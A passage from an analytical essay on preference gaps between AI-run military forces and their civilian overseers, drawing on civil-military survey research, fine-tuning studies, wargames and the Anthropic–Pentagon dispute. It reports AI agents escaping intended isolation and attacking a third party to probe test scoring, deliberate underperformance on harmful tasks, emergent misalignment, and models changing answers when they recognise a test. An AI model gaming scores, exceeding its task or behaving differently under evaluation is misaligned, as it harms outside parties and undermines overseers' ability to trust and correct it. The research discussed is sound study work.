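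Companies, rather than the models themselves, volunteer for military work. Officials also decide which models to keep, and if they drop the ones that refuse requests, procurement will work like a promotion board that favors compliance.

### What training changes

For an AI model, the nearest thing to a military academy is post-training, in which a developer shapes how the model behaves after it has learned to predict text. Some developers write down the character they are aiming for. Anthropic calls its document, which is more than 20,000 words long, a constitution. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes it as both a transparency document and a training tool. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the version published in January 2026 is meant to teach the model how to think as well as tell it what to do. Huntington similarly hoped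 that military professionalism would guide officers where no order did.

Developers can shift a model's politics. *POW* (2025) describes an experiment in which David Rozado changed models' ideological answers by fine-tuning them (training them further on a smaller set of examples) with politically aligned text.

The harder problem is that fine-tuning can change much more than the trainer intended. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure computer code, can make it misbehave on unrelated tasks. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) produced the same effect by fine-tuning an openly available model, Llama-3.3-70B, on risky financial advice. The rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from zero to about 41 percent. The researchers then tried to repair the model by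 shifting its internal activity toward honesty. Its score on an honesty test rose above its original level, but the rate of misaligned answers fell only to between 21 and 24 percent, more than half of what it was before the repair.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage from narrow fine-tuning was broad but uneven, affecting some questions much more than others. They tried different training schedules to find a version that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere, but did not find a strong one. They could also partly predict which answers would go wrong from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, so the effects of fine-tuning depend partly on the model's state beforehand. Scholars of officers have suspected that the effects of socialization likewise depend on who is selected, but have not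 been able to show it.

These experiments suggest that if a defense ministry fine-tuned a model to plan deception against an enemy, the model might also change how it reports to its own commanders. But none of the experiments used military data, and training a model to give bad financial advice is more unusual than training it to do ordinary staff work, so the effect could be much smaller in practice.

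A developer can drastically change a model's answers in one round of training. Military socialization is slow and weak by comparison, since most of the Army officers Urben surveyed reported no change of party. The developer can also keep a copy of the model from before the training and compare it with the trained version, which separates what the model started with from what it learned. Researchers needed a draft lottery to do anything similar with people.

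### Goals learned from reward

Armies reward some conduct with promotion, and officers may come to value whatever earns it. The corresponding process in AI is reinforcement learning, in which a developer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The score only approximates what the developer wants. If a model is trained to maintain vehicles but scored on how many are reported ready, it might learn to report more vehicles as ready without maintaining them any better.

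An incident in July 2026 shows how far AI agents may go in pursuit of a score. OpenAI was testing agents on computer security tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible, when hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A small team from METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored rather than steal the answers. They joined even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

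This closely resembles shirking in Feaver's sense. The agents worked hard and cooperated, but they aimed for a passing mark, while OpenAI wanted to know whether they could do the tasks. They had also misunderstood the scoring. According to METR, they went to great lengths to get around a check that OpenAI had apparently never put in place. A force could therefore suffer because its AI systems are wrong about what their commanders measure.

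The incident is weaker evidence about where this tendency came from. METR did not examine the earlier incidents during training, and it relied on often unreliable AI agents to read much of the material. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants such investigations to determine, among other things, whether developers can trace misbehavior to particular reinforcement learning runs. Reward is a plausible cause, but the impossible tasks and the chance to communicate also mattered. Some agents also took part in experiments that risked failing their own task to gain information for the others, so they were not all simply pursuing their own scores.

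According to Lacquement, officers who treat every casualty as a failure have also learned to focus on a measure, the casualty count, instead of the mission. But officers are rewarded throughout their careers, so a government can change their behavior by changing what it promotes them for. A model may keep a habit after the rewards that produced it have stopped, and then only new training or tighter restrictions will remove it.

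### When the government changes

Officers stay on when a new president takes office, so a change of government can immediately open a gap between their preferences and the government's. But their views can change as they read the news and argue with the new administration, and they are gradually replaced as they retire. A deployed model doesn't change in these ways. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's deployed models are static and that the company cannot update them like ordinary software. It has to train a new model and replace the old one.

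Suppose a government trains a model to call off any strike likely to kill more than two civilians, and voters then elect a government that would call off any strike likely to kill even one. When the new government takes office, every copy of the model still has the old limit. The government can put the new limit in the model's instructions, and a model that follows instructions well will obey it immediately. But the gap persists in decisions that no instruction covers, such as how much doubt about who is in a building should rule out a strike, because there the model relies on what it learned under the previous government.

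Fixed preferences also have an advantage, because nobody can win a model over by socializing with it or promising it a promotion. Once a new model is ready, a government could replace the whole force's preferences at once, which no president can do with human officers. This would close the gap faster than any promotion policy. It would also give each administration a force that shares its preferences, an extreme version of the partisan promotions that Urben warns against.

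Developers could avoid some of this by training a model to defer to whoever lawfully holds office and to have as few policy views of its own as possible. In Feaver's terms, this would put relational goals ahead of functional ones. The model would still need some way to recognize lawful authority when the president, Congress and the courts disagree about it.

### Caution without personal risk

Feaver and Gelpi's tests gave little support to the idea that officers were cautious about casualties because they feared for their own lives. So the fact that a model can't die in battle seems to be little reason to expect an AI-run force to be less cautious than officers.

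The other possible causes carry over to different degrees:

| Possible cause of officers' caution | Could an AI system have an equivalent? |
|---|---|
| The mission isn't worth many lives | Yes, if it judges the national interest as officers do |
| Responsibility for one's own troops | Uncertain. It has never led or trained with them, though a developer could train it to give their lives great weight |
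| Distrust of politicians who abandon missions | Possibly, from the many accounts of Vietnam and Somalia in its training text |
| Fear that losses will count as failure | Yes, if its training penalized casualties |

An AI-run force could therefore be more or less cautious than officers. If the developer scored the AI on exercises and took off points for each death, it might avoid losses more rigidly than a general concerned about his or her career. But if officers' caution comes mainly from having led soldiers, a model could describe that responsibility fluently and still give it little weight when planning an operation. The survey did not establish which cause mattered most, so we cannot use it to predict which outcome to expect. Wargames that put models and officers in the same crisis would be a more direct test.

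The absence of personal risk has a clearer effect on the incentive to shirk. A model has no pension or reputation to lose. If punishment doesn't harm it, the expected penalty is zero however closely civilians watch, and even a small preference gap is enough to make shirking worthwhile. The penalty that kept the commander to a six-month withdrawal in the earlier example would not deter an AI system.

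Officials can still switch a model off or retrain it, but that threat would deter only a model that acted to avoid being replaced, and few governments would want to arm such a model. Because the threat of punishment would do very little, civilians would have to rely on making the preference gap small to begin with and on monitoring to stop bad decisions before they took effect.

### Whose preferences would it have?

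An AI-run force adds a third party, the developer, to Feaver's civilians and officers. The developer shapes the agent before either group uses it. The agent's preferences might reflect what elected civilians want, what the commanders who instruct it every day want, or what the developer thought wise.

An AI system that did whatever its commander asked would act on the commander's preferences even where they differed from the president's. If a general wanted to slow down a withdrawal, a loyal AI staff would help him do it, whereas some human staff officers might object or tell someone. A model that deferred only to civilians would create the opposite problem, because officers would have a staff that second-guessed them.

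The developer's influence became a public issue in a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US defense department, which now calls itself the Department of War. An order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the undisputed facts. Since March 2025 the department had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work. The terms of use always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

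Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation, which he signed on March 3.

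The Pentagon and Anthropic both said they agreed on much. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in developing autonomous weapons that operate without humans, according to the German broadcaster DW. Anthropic wrote in March that operational decisions were the military's role, and that its two exceptions concerned only broad areas of use. If we take these statements at face value, the dispute was mostly about who decides, which is also the issue in the surveys' questions on whether officers should advise or insist.

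Anthropic gave two kinds of reason, one technical and the other about values. Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, an objection that a more reliable model would resolve. He also argued that AI can undermine democracy in some cases, and better technology would not resolve that concern.

The usage limits were terms in a contract, and the court found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see the department's prompts. Officials said they also feared a preference in the model itself. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s Soul Creates a Supply Chain Risk* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, objecting to "a different policy preference that is baked into the model". In an interview that Semafor quotes, he traced the model's bias to the company's "constitution, their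 culture, their people". Michael was describing a preference gap in an AI system and attributing it to something like selection and socialization.

He had some basis for the general worry. Özden (2026) infers in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* that Claude Gov, as Anthropic describes it, would refuse fewer requests than the commercial model but could still refuse some. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court saw no sign that the agency suspected malice.

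Accepting "all lawful uses" would have removed the terms in the contract without changing the model's trained tendencies. The same is true of any other developer's model. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI, and relied instead on its claim that it could not trust the company.

Two courts reached different results under different laws. On August 27 the district court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and that the first law covered only sabotage by an adversary. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under the second law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law covers a risk from "any person", and that the majority thought Anthropic's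 training of Claude could constrain operations even if the company could not change the model afterward. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge thought this law also required malice.

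The case remains open. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and on November 18 the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The government's strongest argument, which doesn't depend on bad faith by anyone, is made by Thayer (2026) in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argues that a vendor which reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether a critical system will work when needed. Feaver's "right to be wrong" supports this argument, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. The reply is that no company has to sell its product for every purpose and that, as the district court said, the department was free to buy from somebody else. But the next developer will also have trained a model with some preferences, so switching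 only moves the problem. If all the leading developers trained models with similar preferences, being free to choose between them would help little.

### Could training do better than recruitment?

There is a good case that an AI-run force would have a smaller preference gap than any officer corps. A recruit arrives with about 18 years of upbringing that the army did not choose and can barely alter. A developer can train a model on examples of what the government wants, test it on thousands of cases, and train it again if the answers are wrong. The department already tests each new Claude model before approving it, by comparing its responses to realistic prompts with those of humans and earlier models. An army cannot test a general on 10,000 invented crises before promoting him, or retrain him from the beginning if he does badly.

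Training might also remove unintended sources of the human gap. A model has no family tradition of service, and it won't adopt a party because the people around it at West Point seem to support it. If the government knows what it wants and can recognize it in examples, it could probably get a model to agree with it more closely than most colonels do.

That condition is hard to meet. Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from December to March and could not agree on wording for two restrictions. A government would have to specify its preferences on thousands of questions, and the YouGov surveys suggest that many civilians have no opinion even on basic ones. Where the government gives no answer, the answer will come from the developer or the training text. Requiring operations to be lawful would not settle these questions either, since many quite different operations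 are lawful.

Even a perfect set of examples covers only the cases in it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes that language models can produce responses that diverge from their trainers' goals, and that the risk rises when the models act with little human supervision. Suppose a model matches the government's choice in 99 percent of tested cases. In the field, it does equally well on the 95 percent of decisions that resemble the tests, but it matches only 80 percent of the time on the other 5 percent, which are unlike anything in the tests. The overall rate of disagreement is just under 2 percent (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95), but more than half of the disagreements come from the unfamiliar cases, which in a war may be the decisions a president cares about most.

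People also behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations, and many generals who did well in exercises have failed in war. Training has the greatest advantage for routine decisions that a government can describe in advance, such as when a patrol may open fire. In a crisis that nobody foresaw, the advantage depends on how the model generalizes, and the fine-tuning experiments give little reason for confidence about that. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the government's lawyers told the district court that AI models are "staggeringly enormous and opaque". They were arguing against Anthropic, but a government that trained its own model would face the same opacity. The court noted that the department had not explained why its testing would fail to reveal hidden biases.

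## Whether a gap in AI-run forces could be measured

A government looking for a preference gap would have to compare models with people on questions that have no correct answer, such as how many deaths a mission is worth. Researchers have tried to measure models' preferences with questionnaires, choices between pairs of outcomes, and simulated crises. Most of these studies compare models only with one another, so they don't measure how models' preferences differ from people's.

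### Questionnaires

The simplest method is to ask a model the questions that pollsters have already asked people. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues did this with 1,498 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. They found that some models trained on human feedback expressed only the dominant view of certain groups. One of these, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, approved of Joe Biden more than 99 percent of the time, and no large group of real voters is that united. The model is long obsolete, but the method is still attractive because the human answers needed for comparison already exist.

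The main weakness of surveying a model is that its answers can depend on things that should not matter. Suppose a model has no view on whether to withdraw troops, but picks the first option 70 percent of the time. If "withdraw" always comes first, a survey will find 70 percent support for withdrawal. If the researcher shuffles the options, support falls to 50 percent, which correctly suggests that the model has no preference. This seems to happen in practice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models' answers to opinion surveys changed with the wording and became closer to random when the options were shuffled.

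They then measured the problem on military questions. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear weapons, and the researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country being advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered every prompt five times, with the options in a new random order each time. In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of prompts.

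Five identical answers in a row is a demanding standard. A model that gave its usual answer 84.5 percent of the time would meet it on only 43 percent of prompts (0.845⁵ = 0.43). If every prompt were like that, at least four of the five answers would match on about 83 percent of prompts, but the observed figure was only 67 percent. The inconsistency must therefore be concentrated in some prompts. Models answered many questions fairly consistently and came much closer to guessing on others, so a single reliability score would not show which military questions a government could trust them on.

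Seven of the eight models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons most often when advising North Korea, and three chose these options more often when the prompt described a threat to the state's survival and raised a nuclear strike as a possible response. These differences are not necessarily errors, since a good adviser might advise North Korea and France differently. A change that depends only on language is harder to defend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same nuclear crisis in different languages, and Jensen and his colleagues report that some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

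### Choosing between pairs of outcomes

Economists often learn what people want by having them choose between options. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 AI models, using 500 outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes and told it to answer only "A" or "B", then repeated the question with the order reversed.

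From many such choices they estimated a utility scale, which gives each outcome a number for how much the model favors it. They assumed that an outcome's value to the model varies a little from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The chance that the model picks A over B is then

*P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))*

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the observed choices.

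Suppose outcomes A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula predicts that the model will pick A over B and B over C 84 percent of the time each, and A over C 98 percent of the time. If it picks A over C only 60 percent of the time, the means and variances describe its preferences poorly. Researchers check for this by holding back some of the choices and testing whether the means and variances fitted to the rest predict them.

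Mazeika and his colleagues found that larger models' preferences fit such a scale better. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in less than 1 percent of the sets of three options that the researchers sampled. More capable models also had more similar scales, which is further evidence that a government might not avoid a preference by switching developers.

The method can reveal trade-offs that a direct question would miss. The researchers compared different numbers of lives saved in different countries and estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The same model might deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. A defense ministry would want to know about this tendency before letting a model help choose targets.

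Paired choices would also improve on the Triangle survey's casualty question, where a few enormous answers inflated the averages. A researcher could ask a model to choose between an outcome in which the government of Congo falls and one in which it survives but 50 Americans die, then raise the number of deaths to 100, 500 or 5,000. The model's limit is the number of deaths at which it picks each outcome half the time. Mazeika and his colleagues used the same approach with money, asking models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums later.

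Two studies from June 2026 cast doubt on how much these scales mean. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether models that prefer A to B still prefer A after A is improved. They took 100 outcomes from the earlier study, wrote seven versions of each from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should choose the outcome at least as often each time it improves. GPT-5.4 met this standard in 41 percent of comparisons when it answered immediately and 59 percent when it had time to reason. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini met it in 54 and 74 percent, respectively.

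One small dip anywhere among the seven versions counts as a failure, so the models may be more coherent than the percentages suggest. But the study shows that a scale can fit one list of outcomes well and fail when the outcomes change slightly. It also suggests that a government should test a model with the reasoning settings the model will use in service.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's preferences affect how well it works. They first fitted preference scales for seven models, and the scales predicted choices held back from the fitting with 94 percent accuracy. Then they had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition, whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high in some cases and low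 in others. Other AI models judged the entries without knowing which outcome each was written for, and they preferred the work done for the favored outcome 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance.

The models could do better work, since telling them to make an effort produced the preferred entry 77 percent of the time. So an AI system that disliked a president's policy might still plan that policy as carefully as one it liked. This is the most encouraging result so far for anyone worried about AI systems shirking.

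There was an exception when winning would fund something plainly harmful. The judges then preferred the model's work over work with no sponsor only 40.5 percent of the time, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. Zhou and Ackerman say this looks like deliberate underperformance. Much military work is harmful by design, but nobody has yet shown whether models do it less well for that reason.

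Preferences may also affect a model's advice more than its effort. When Mazeika and his colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60 percent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman cite another study in which preferences predicted a model's advice on donations and its refusals, but had mixed or no effects on its performance. If the same holds for military work, a president should worry more about which options an AI staff presents than about how diligently it carries out the one he picks.

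Some inconsistency may also come from error rather than weak preference. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates both at once from a set of economic choice tasks. It assumes that a model usually favors the better option but sometimes lapses and picks at random. A model that lapses 10 percent of the time will choose even an option it overwhelmingly prefers only 95 percent of the time, because half of its random picks will be the other option. Without this correction, an error-prone model would appear to have more moderate preferences than it does.

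### Wargames and simulated crises

People answering a questionnaire make one decision at a time, whereas a crisis requires a series of them. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts played a wargame in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models simulated teams playing the same game. The players advised the president during a confrontation near the Taiwan Strait between an American carrier group and many Chinese militia boats. They first set rules of engagement, including rules for a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the players had to recommend what to do next.

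There were 21 possible actions over the two rounds. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, showed no statistically significant difference from the experts in how often it chose 16 of them. The same was true of GPT-4 for ten actions and GPT-4o for nine. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated games, however, the study could easily miss a difference of less than about 18 percentage points for an action that half the teams chose. Some of the apparent agreement may therefore be undetected disagreement.

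Where the models and the experts clearly differed, the models were more warlike on some choices and less so on others. In the first round, all three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to recommend letting the AI weapon select targets automatically, and after the misfire all three were more likely to recommend increasing defense production.

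The president in the game ranked protecting American service members first, then limiting damage to the carrier group, then avoiding escalation. When given these priorities, GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. These choices were consistent with the president's orders, which put his own troops' lives first but left the models to decide how much escalation that justified. A preference gap could be largest in such judgments.

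Members of the simulated teams also made short statements and nearly always agreed, in what the researchers call "farcical harmony". Describing every player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what a team did. This is a serious problem for using models as stand-ins for officers, because a model told to answer as a cautious colonel may not answer like one.

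The study also doesn't quite measure the models' own preferences, because the researchers told them to imitate a team of people. The experts came from universities, intelligence agencies, the military and government, so they were not a sample of officers or of the public. But the wargame gave people and models the same decisions, as any measurement of the gap would have to do. The models are now several generations old, so the study's design is more useful than its results.

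Full wargames are slow, so *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 short scenarios involving the same kind of decision. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o recommended force least often, and Qwen2 72B and the small version of Llama 3.1 most often. The larger version of Llama 3.1 chose force 26 percentage points less often than the small one, so even models from the same developer can differ widely.

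In scenarios with only two options, three of the models recommended force more than half the time when advising the United States and Britain, but no model did so for China, Russia or India. Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the three, but when the researchers added the option of threatening force, it mostly chose that instead. How aggressive this model looked therefore depended partly on whether it had a moderate option. Jensen and his colleagues did not test the scenarios on people, though they suggest that others should.

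*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most elaborate simulation so far. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with each model playing each of the others six times and itself once. Both sides moved at the same time. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

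Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. Their most conciliatory action was to return to the starting position.

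GPT-5.2's behavior depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne acknowledges that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, a government that had tested this model only in open-ended crises would have thought it too passive, and could have been badly surprised by its behavior under a deadline.

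These results look very different from the nuclear benchmark's, where no model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than about 2 percent of its answers on escalation. Part of the difference arises because Payne's models had many chances to use them in each game. The games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model that used nuclear weapons on 2 percent of its turns would do so at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). The rest probably comes from the setting, since Payne's models faced an opponent who was also escalating and played a game that one side would win. Most of the models were also different.

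Payne's simulation shows that these models can behave aggressively, but not how much they differ from officers or civilians. No people played his game, and officers might take more risks in a game than on a questionnaire. Comparing his results with the caution of officers in the Triangle survey therefore doesn't establish that AI commanders would be far more aggressive.

Payne recorded what the models announced separately from what they did on the same turn, which is useful for studying shirking because it shows both stated and revealed preferences. Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low. At middle levels of escalation, it went further than announced 70 percent of the time. Deceiving an enemy is part of war, so this is not evidence that the model would deceive its own commander. A version of the game in which the models had to report to a president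 as well as signal to an enemy could test whether they would.

### A Triangle survey for models

A government could combine these methods in one survey of officers, civilians and the models it plans to use. The civilians would include the general public and the civilian elite, and the researchers would report a separate gap for each party's supporters. The survey would include officers because an AI-run force might have preferences closer to civilians' than today's officers do, even if a gap remains.

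Many of the Triangle survey's questions would work with little change, but some need replacing:

| Triangle question | Use with a model |
|---|---|
| Acceptable deaths in Congo, Iraq and Taiwan | Keep the missions, but offer pairs of outcomes with set numbers of deaths |
| Whether the military should advise, advocate or insist | Keep, then test what the model does when a president overrules it |
| Who should have the final say on using force | Keep |
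| Whether the respondent would leave the service | Replace with whether the model refuses a task or does it badly |
| Party and church attendance | Drop, since a model has neither |

The researchers would write perhaps ten versions of each question with the same meaning, and shuffle the options each time. They would also vary the president's party, which the Triangle researchers could not do. With 20 questions, ten wordings, five orders of the options, two presidents and ten repetitions, each model would give 20,000 answers, less than half as many as each model gave in the nuclear benchmark. People could not reasonably be asked the same question a thousand times, so each person would see one randomly chosen wording of each question. Everyone would answer on a screen, to avoid the Triangle survey's mixture of telephone and paper.

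The survey would have to test the same models the force will use, with the same instructions and software tools. An ordinary commercial version would be a poor substitute, since the version for national security work may refuse different things. Researchers should ask the model what it would recommend in its actual job, not what a typical officer would say, because asking it to imitate an officer works badly.

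Some questions should stay secret. If a model's training text includes a published survey and people's answers to it, the model may repeat those answers without acting on them. Most of the foreign policy benchmark's scenarios were withheld for a similar reason. With a fixed core of secret questions, the government could repeat the survey with each new model and after each election, and avoid the two-decade gap that followed the Triangle survey.

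The survey should also include tasks for the models to carry out, because answers alone cannot reveal shirking. Researchers could find out whether a model favors withdrawing in six months or in two years, then order it to plan each withdrawal separately. Reviewers who don't know its preference would judge both plans, as in Zhou and Ackerman's competition. A six-month withdrawal may simply be harder to plan, so the comparison needs a second model with the opposite preference. If each model does worse on the plan it dislikes, difficulty can't explain the result.

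### Why a thousand copies are not a thousand respondents

A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen officers has a margin of error of about three points. It would be a mistake to claim the same precision for 1,000 answers from one model, because copies of a model resemble each other much more than officers do. Statisticians adjust for this with a formula for the number of independent answers that would carry the same information:

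*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)*

Here *n* is the number of answers, and the correlation measures how alike two answers from the same model are, compared with answers from different models. A correlation of zero means that every answer is independent, while a correlation of one means that every answer after the first is a repeat.

If the correlation between one model's answers is 0.9, then 1,000 answers are equivalent to 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.9) = 1,000 / 900.1, or about 1.1 independent answers. Asking a million times would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1. Ten unrelated models answering 100 times each would give the equivalent of about 11 independent answers. Real models share much of their training text, so ten of them would give fewer.

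Whether this matters depends on what the researcher wants to know. A thousand answers from one model are nearly useless for learning about AI models in general, but they are as informative as their number suggests for learning how that model answers a particular question. If an entire force runs on that model, it is the model the government cares about.

Repeating a question doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from its wording. Suppose a model favors withdrawal 62 percent of the time on average over ten wordings, but its support varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 15 points. The margin of error on that average is about 11 points, however many times the researcher repeats each wording. He can reduce it only by writing more versions of the question. For the same reason, Jensen and his colleagues based the margins of error in their nuclear benchmark on its 151 scenarios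 rather than its roughly 380,000 answers.

### Reticent officers and models that recognize a test

Some officers don't reply to surveys, and others give guarded answers. Models nearly always reply, but sometimes the reply is a refusal. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* reports that several models would not answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike. All nine models took part once the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game, but a model may treat a game differently from a real decision.

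The more serious problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including several released in 2026, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of low or high chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost, and each model rated each scenario ten times. He then repeated the experiment but added one sentence telling the models they were being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model became less willing.

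The extra sentence also appeared to change which facts most affected the models' answers. Without it, the chance of success had the largest effect for 17 models, but with it, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12. This was mainly because success and domestic support had less effect, while the effect of civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall. An official who saw only the announced test would have concluded that civilian deaths had the largest effect on most of these models' answers, which was not true when the test was unannounced.

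The experiment doesn't show that the models were trying to deceive anyone, because the extra sentence mentioned human values as well as a test. Chupilkin could not separate the effects of the two, so some models may have taken the sentence as an instruction to be more humane. The experiment also doesn't show how models behave when nobody announces a test. He cites research which found that models can sometimes tell a test from ordinary use without being told. If some of the 20 models had already guessed that his artificial scenario was a test, their behavior in real use could differ from both sets of answers.

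Officers and models probably both distort their answers toward what they expect the questioner to approve of. Researchers have better ways to reduce this in people, since an anonymous questionnaire removes most of the risk of answering honestly and a list experiment removes more. Anonymity doesn't help with a model that changes its answers because it recognizes a test. The best available check is to compare the model's behavior in announced tests with its behavior in tests that look like ordinary work. A large difference is a clear warning, but a small one is only mildly reassuring, since the model may have recognized both as tests.

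### What models permit that officers do not

In other respects, models are much easier to study. A researcher can ask each question in a new conversation, so neither fatigue nor earlier answers affect the response. An officer who has just answered a question about Congo will still have that answer in mind when asked about Iraq.

A researcher testing a model can also change one fact at a time. Feaver and Gelpi had to infer why officers were cautious about casualties by comparing officers of different ages and jobs. With a model, they could have separately varied the value of the mission, the president's commitment to it and the penalty for losses, as Chupilkin did with his five facts. Most officers would tire of answering his 32 combinations, and asking them each one ten times would be impractical. However, the results would explain only the model's caution, and officers might be cautious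 for different reasons.

Researchers can also partly inspect a model's internal activity. Mazeika and his colleagues trained a simple statistical tool, called a probe, on a model's internal activity as it processed the description of an outcome, to predict how highly the model would rank that outcome. In larger models, the probe predicted choices nearly as well as the utility scale did. This suggests that the ranking exists in some form inside the model before it answers, though it doesn't prove that the model uses the ranking to choose. The method requires access to the model's internals, which a developer may not give to its customers.

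A probe might help when a model recognizes that it is being tested. If announcing a test lowered a model's stated willingness to go to war but left its internal ranking unchanged, the government would have reason to distrust the answer. But researchers train the probe on the model's own choices. If the model made those choices because it recognized a test, the probe will have learned to predict how it behaves in tests.
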